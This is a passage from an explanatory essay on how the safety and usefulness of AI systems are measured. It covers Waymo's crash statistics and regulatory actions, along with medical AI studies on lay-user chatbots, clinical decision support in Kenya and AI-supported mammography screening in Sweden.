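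Waymo can detect some bad updates quickly by counting common types of crashes. At four million miles a week, its fleet should have about three injury crashes a week. If an update raised that rate to the human benchmark, the fleet would have about 15, and Waymo would notice within days. But the fleet has a crash with a serious injury only about once in 90 million miles. An update that doubled this rate would add roughly one such crash every five months, so nobody could detect the change from those crashes before several newer versions had replaced the update.

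### What regulators ask for

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on April 28, 2026. A maker of ordinary cars must usually complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing without one, and another 50,000 before offering the cars for general use, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The figure for heavy trucks is 500,000 miles in each phase, according to Trucking Dive.

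These distances are far too short to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. At the crash rate RAND gives for human drivers, a car would have an average of 0.19 reported crashes in 100,000 miles. A car with five times that rate would have a 39% chance of driving the same distance without one. The requirement is better understood as a way to catch major faults and give the company practice in running its cars.

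California therefore also asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe enough. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews it and may consult outside experts. Companies that carry passengers must meet separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission. The new rules leave those requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

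Federal oversight of Waymo's school-bus problem began after the cars were in service. NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of incidents and recommends changes.

| Requirement or action | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| California's minimum test miles | Accumulated miles |
| California's safety case | Tests and arguments about competence |
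| Federal crash reporting | Realized results |
| Federal defect investigations and recalls | Incidents, followed by an inquiry into their cause |

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of a specific weakness, despite their good overall record. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that the DMV cited repeated incidents of this kind. Waymo said that nobody was injured at the site and there were no collisions. Its low crash rate could not justify keeping the cars on freeways, because the published comparison excludes freeways, where the company has driven too few miles to compare.

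To return to California freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. More trouble-free freeway miles would be poor evidence of this, since few of them would pass through a closed construction site. Testing the cars on hundreds of different closures would be much more informative. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was also the second time in 2026 that Waymo had to halt freeway rides in the state over safety, so there was reason to ask for more than another announcement of a fix.

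### Miles, arguments and the people on the road

The best argument for counting miles is that real roads contain situations no test designer thought of. Miles and crashes are also hard for a company to dispute, and they measure the whole service, including the remote assistants. Tests and safety cases can cover rare dangers, and a regulator can demand them for a new version before it carries passengers. But they depend on someone anticipating the right dangers, and the company usually writes its own safety case. Waymo says it evaluates every candidate release against set criteria, and the August 2025 release presumably met them despite having the school-bus fault.

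The objection to relying on miles driven is that public roads become the test site. Children getting off a school bus, unlike the car's passengers, have not agreed to take part in a trial. According to The Robot Report, Austin's school district counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, including one while a student was still in the road and five after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were traveling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined to suspend service because it believed its latest fixes were sufficient.

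Waymo answers the general objection by arguing that waiting also leads to deaths. It cites another RAND study, which found that allowing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. By Waymo's own figures, human drivers would have had 55 more serious crashes over the same miles. This is a good argument for keeping a fleet on the road once it has such a record, but it is less helpful for the first million miles, when nobody yet knows whether the cars are safer. It also doesn't answer Austin's request, which would have kept the cars out of the situation they were known to handle badly for only a few hours a day.

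Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. They expected some uncertainty to remain when the public first used the cars, whatever testing had been done. Limits on particular roads or hours fit that approach because they reduce the risk from a known fault while the fleet keeps driving elsewhere. There is less agreement on who should set the limits. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that transportation officials in San Diego want more local control, partly because of an incident at a trolley station there. Waymo plans to continue testing on California's freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

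## Medicine: high test scores and results with patients

A driverless car carries out its own decisions, but most medical AI gives information to a person, who then decides what to do. The result depends on the model, the person, and how well they communicate. People using a model can therefore do much worse than the model does alone, as an experiment at the University of Oxford found.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people work out what is wrong with them and where to seek care. Models could already pass written medical licensing exams, and some people had suggested them as a "new front door" to healthcare.

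### Ten scenarios, three models and 1,298 people

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, most of whom worked through two of ten written scenarios. Each scenario described a person at home with symptoms, and the causes ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions, and participants were counted as correct if they named any one of them.

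The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
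|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | somewhat under 50% | not significantly different |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in barely a third. The control group did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that somewhat under half of them succeeded. Using the models made no significant difference to how well people judged the level of care needed. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

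The 95% figure makes the models look more capable than they were, because it gives full credit for one relevant condition even if the others on the model's list were wrong. A patient mainly needs to know whether to call an ambulance or wait for an appointment, and the models alone got the level of care right only 56.3% of the time. People using the models scored about 60 percentage points lower than the models alone on naming conditions but only about 12 points lower on the level of care, so many of the wrong decisions about care can't be blamed on the users.

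### Where the competence was lost

When given the full scenario, the models mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time, but they did so in 66 to 73% of conversations with participants. Participants then left about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors deal with this by taking a history, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the accepted one in 66 cases.

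The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the hemorrhage in very similar words, but the models correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes from the second conversation. The participant mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache.

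The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants were hardly better than chance at recognizing the correct ones. Two of them seem to have judged the model as they would a person. One remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

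By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the models had the ability to name a relevant condition, because they did so reliably when given a complete description of the case. But a person with a headache seldom writes a complete description. The model's score when tested alone is closer to the results a doctor could get with it than to those most patients will get. That score may still be the right one for a system that reads a full medical record, provided that whoever receives the advice can judge it.

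### Why simulated patients did not reveal the problem

Developers often test medical models with exam questions. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions on the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a standard set based on licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario. An exam question already contains the relevant facts, so it doesn't test whether a model can obtain them.

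Testing with simulated patients requires the model to hold a conversation, but it still produced results well above those of the human participants. The researchers ran 300 conversations in which copies of GPT-4o replaced the participants and were told to act as patients without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time.

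The simulations also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. If they predicted human scores perfectly, each extra point in the simulated score would go with one extra point in the human score. For the level of care, the human score rose by only 0.20 to 0.33 points, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, but even their upper limits are well below 1.

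The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. This is probably because one model played every patient and used the same description in much the same way each time. Some real participants forgot details or asked leading questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one held back information to test the chatbot.

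### Have newer models closed the gap?

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so its models are several generations old. A newer model might prompt users for missing symptoms and give one clear recommendation instead of a list, which would address both losses. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better.

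A trial by Google suggests that the way a chatbot conducts a conversation affects how well it prepares patients for a doctor's appointment. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for an appointment. All of them used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but some got a plain chatbot and others got one instructed to gather the patient's background, explain what to expect and build a list of questions. Doctors who didn't know the study's design rated the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of conversations with the structured version and 50.6% with the plain one. Among patients who answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared after the structured version and 57.0% after the plain one.

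Since the model was the same, the instructions must have made the difference. A maintainer's guidelines might likewise have made a difference for METR's coding agents, which had one attempt and no feedback. But the trial had no group without AI and didn't test whether patients reached the right diagnosis or the right level of care. The doctors reviewed only completed conversations, and about 42% of conversations were never completed. Their ratings didn't correlate significantly with the patients' own, so patients' feeling well prepared is poor evidence that the preparation was good.

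Google has also tested a diagnostic chatbot on 98 real patients in Boston, who used it up to five days before an appointment. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, its suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is better evidence about real patients than any written scenario, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the chatbot helped.

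Other results are mixed. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 written cases, without human users. The product missed some of the most urgent referrals, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, so part of the problem in the Oxford study remained in a 2026 product. A user's medical training seems to help a lot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which findings to report and can tell a plausible suggestion from a poor one.

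None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison with a recent model, so they don't show whether its finding holds for current models. The closest match is a Chinese trial with 6,360 participants, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which compared AI help with ordinary internet searches. Its registry entry lists it as completed in July 2025.

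### Better decisions without clearly better outcomes

A trial in Kenya went further and tracked what happened to patients after an AI advised their clinicians. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and warn them of possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinician, Njeri, credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at the same clinics, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

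In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts who reviewed a sample of the notes were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so a modest benefit is possible, but the trial didn't establish one.

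One obstacle was that the clinicians often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious kind of alert, and judged about 92% of its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered 71.6% of these decisions about how far to follow it unjustified. So trained users also fail to use some of a model's competence, though at a later stage than the Oxford participants, who often didn't give the model the facts.

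Most primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves few bad outcomes to prevent. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite.

### AI in breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial of mammography, X-ray screening for breast cancer, had about that many participants. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,915 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read the images and helped them spot suspicious areas. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the system as Transpara, version 1.7.0.

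| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that the radiologists had 44% less reading work, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

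Information was less likely to be lost in this trial than in the Oxford study. The AI received the whole image in a standard form, so nobody had to decide what to tell it, and radiologists knew how to check the areas it marked. The trial also measured radiologists and AI together, as a hospital would use them.

### What detection stands in for

Women go to breast cancer screening to avoid dying of the disease or needing harsh treatment for an advanced cancer. Detecting more cancers serves those aims only if earlier treatment changes the outcome. Some cancers would have been just as treatable at the next screening. Others grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding them leads to treatment the woman didn't need.

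Sensitivity can't separate these cases. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the "interval" cancers found between screenings. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with 262 and 93 without it. If the AI group had found the 76 extra cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers, whether or not finding them spared anyone a later diagnosis.

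Interval cancers are a better stand-in, because screening missed them or they grew quickly after it. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The difference could easily be due to chance, although ecancer presents it as an established reduction. If the true difference is 12%, a trial would need more than half a million women to have about an even chance of a statistically significant result. The Swedish trial was designed to test whether AI makes interval cancers more than 20% more common, which is easier to answer, and the upper limit of 18% was just low enough to rule that out.

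Encouragingly, the gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, not in those still confined to the place where they began, which are more likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89. But these results don't show how many deaths the AI prevented. Suppose 40 women in the control group would eventually die of breast cancer and AI prevented one in five such deaths. The AI group would then have 32 deaths, and chance alone often produces a difference of eight between numbers that small.

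A hospital short of radiologists doesn't need to know whether AI saves lives before using it. It has reason enough if AI saves almost half the reading work and outcomes are about as good. A hospital that adopted AI to save lives would be relying on a plausible inference from how well it detects disease.

### What a hospital or regulator can infer

For a hospital choosing a medical AI, a low test score is more informative than a high one. A model that picks the right level of care only 56% of the time when given the whole case isn't ready to advise patients on its own, and the hospital can learn this without involving patients or spending much money. A high score justifies paying for a trial with people.

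A trial of people and AI working together can support a decision to deploy, but only for a similar combination. The Swedish trial compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, so a hospital where one radiologist reads each mammogram would be making a different comparison. The outcome a trial measures matters as much as who takes part. The Kenyan trial would look like a clear success if judged only by the ratings of the notes.

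Monitoring after approval can find harms that are too rare for a trial to detect. The Boston study had no safety stops in 98 conversations, but the calculation that RAND used for driverless cars shows that this is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, or 30,000 stops in a million conversations. Monitoring can also show whether a software update has changed the results. But it usually has no control group, so a hospital that sees fewer interval cancers after buying an AI system can't be sure that the system is the reason. It also misses people who never come in, such as someone who stays at home because a chatbot suggested they had a migraine.

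The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to carry out a clinical evaluation, take account of the intended users' knowledge and training, and keep collecting data once the device is on the market. The regulation doesn't always require a randomized trial, so a hospital still has to check what the evaluation consisted of. It covers software only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. A mammography system clearly qualifies, but a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside the regulation even if many people ask it about their symptoms.
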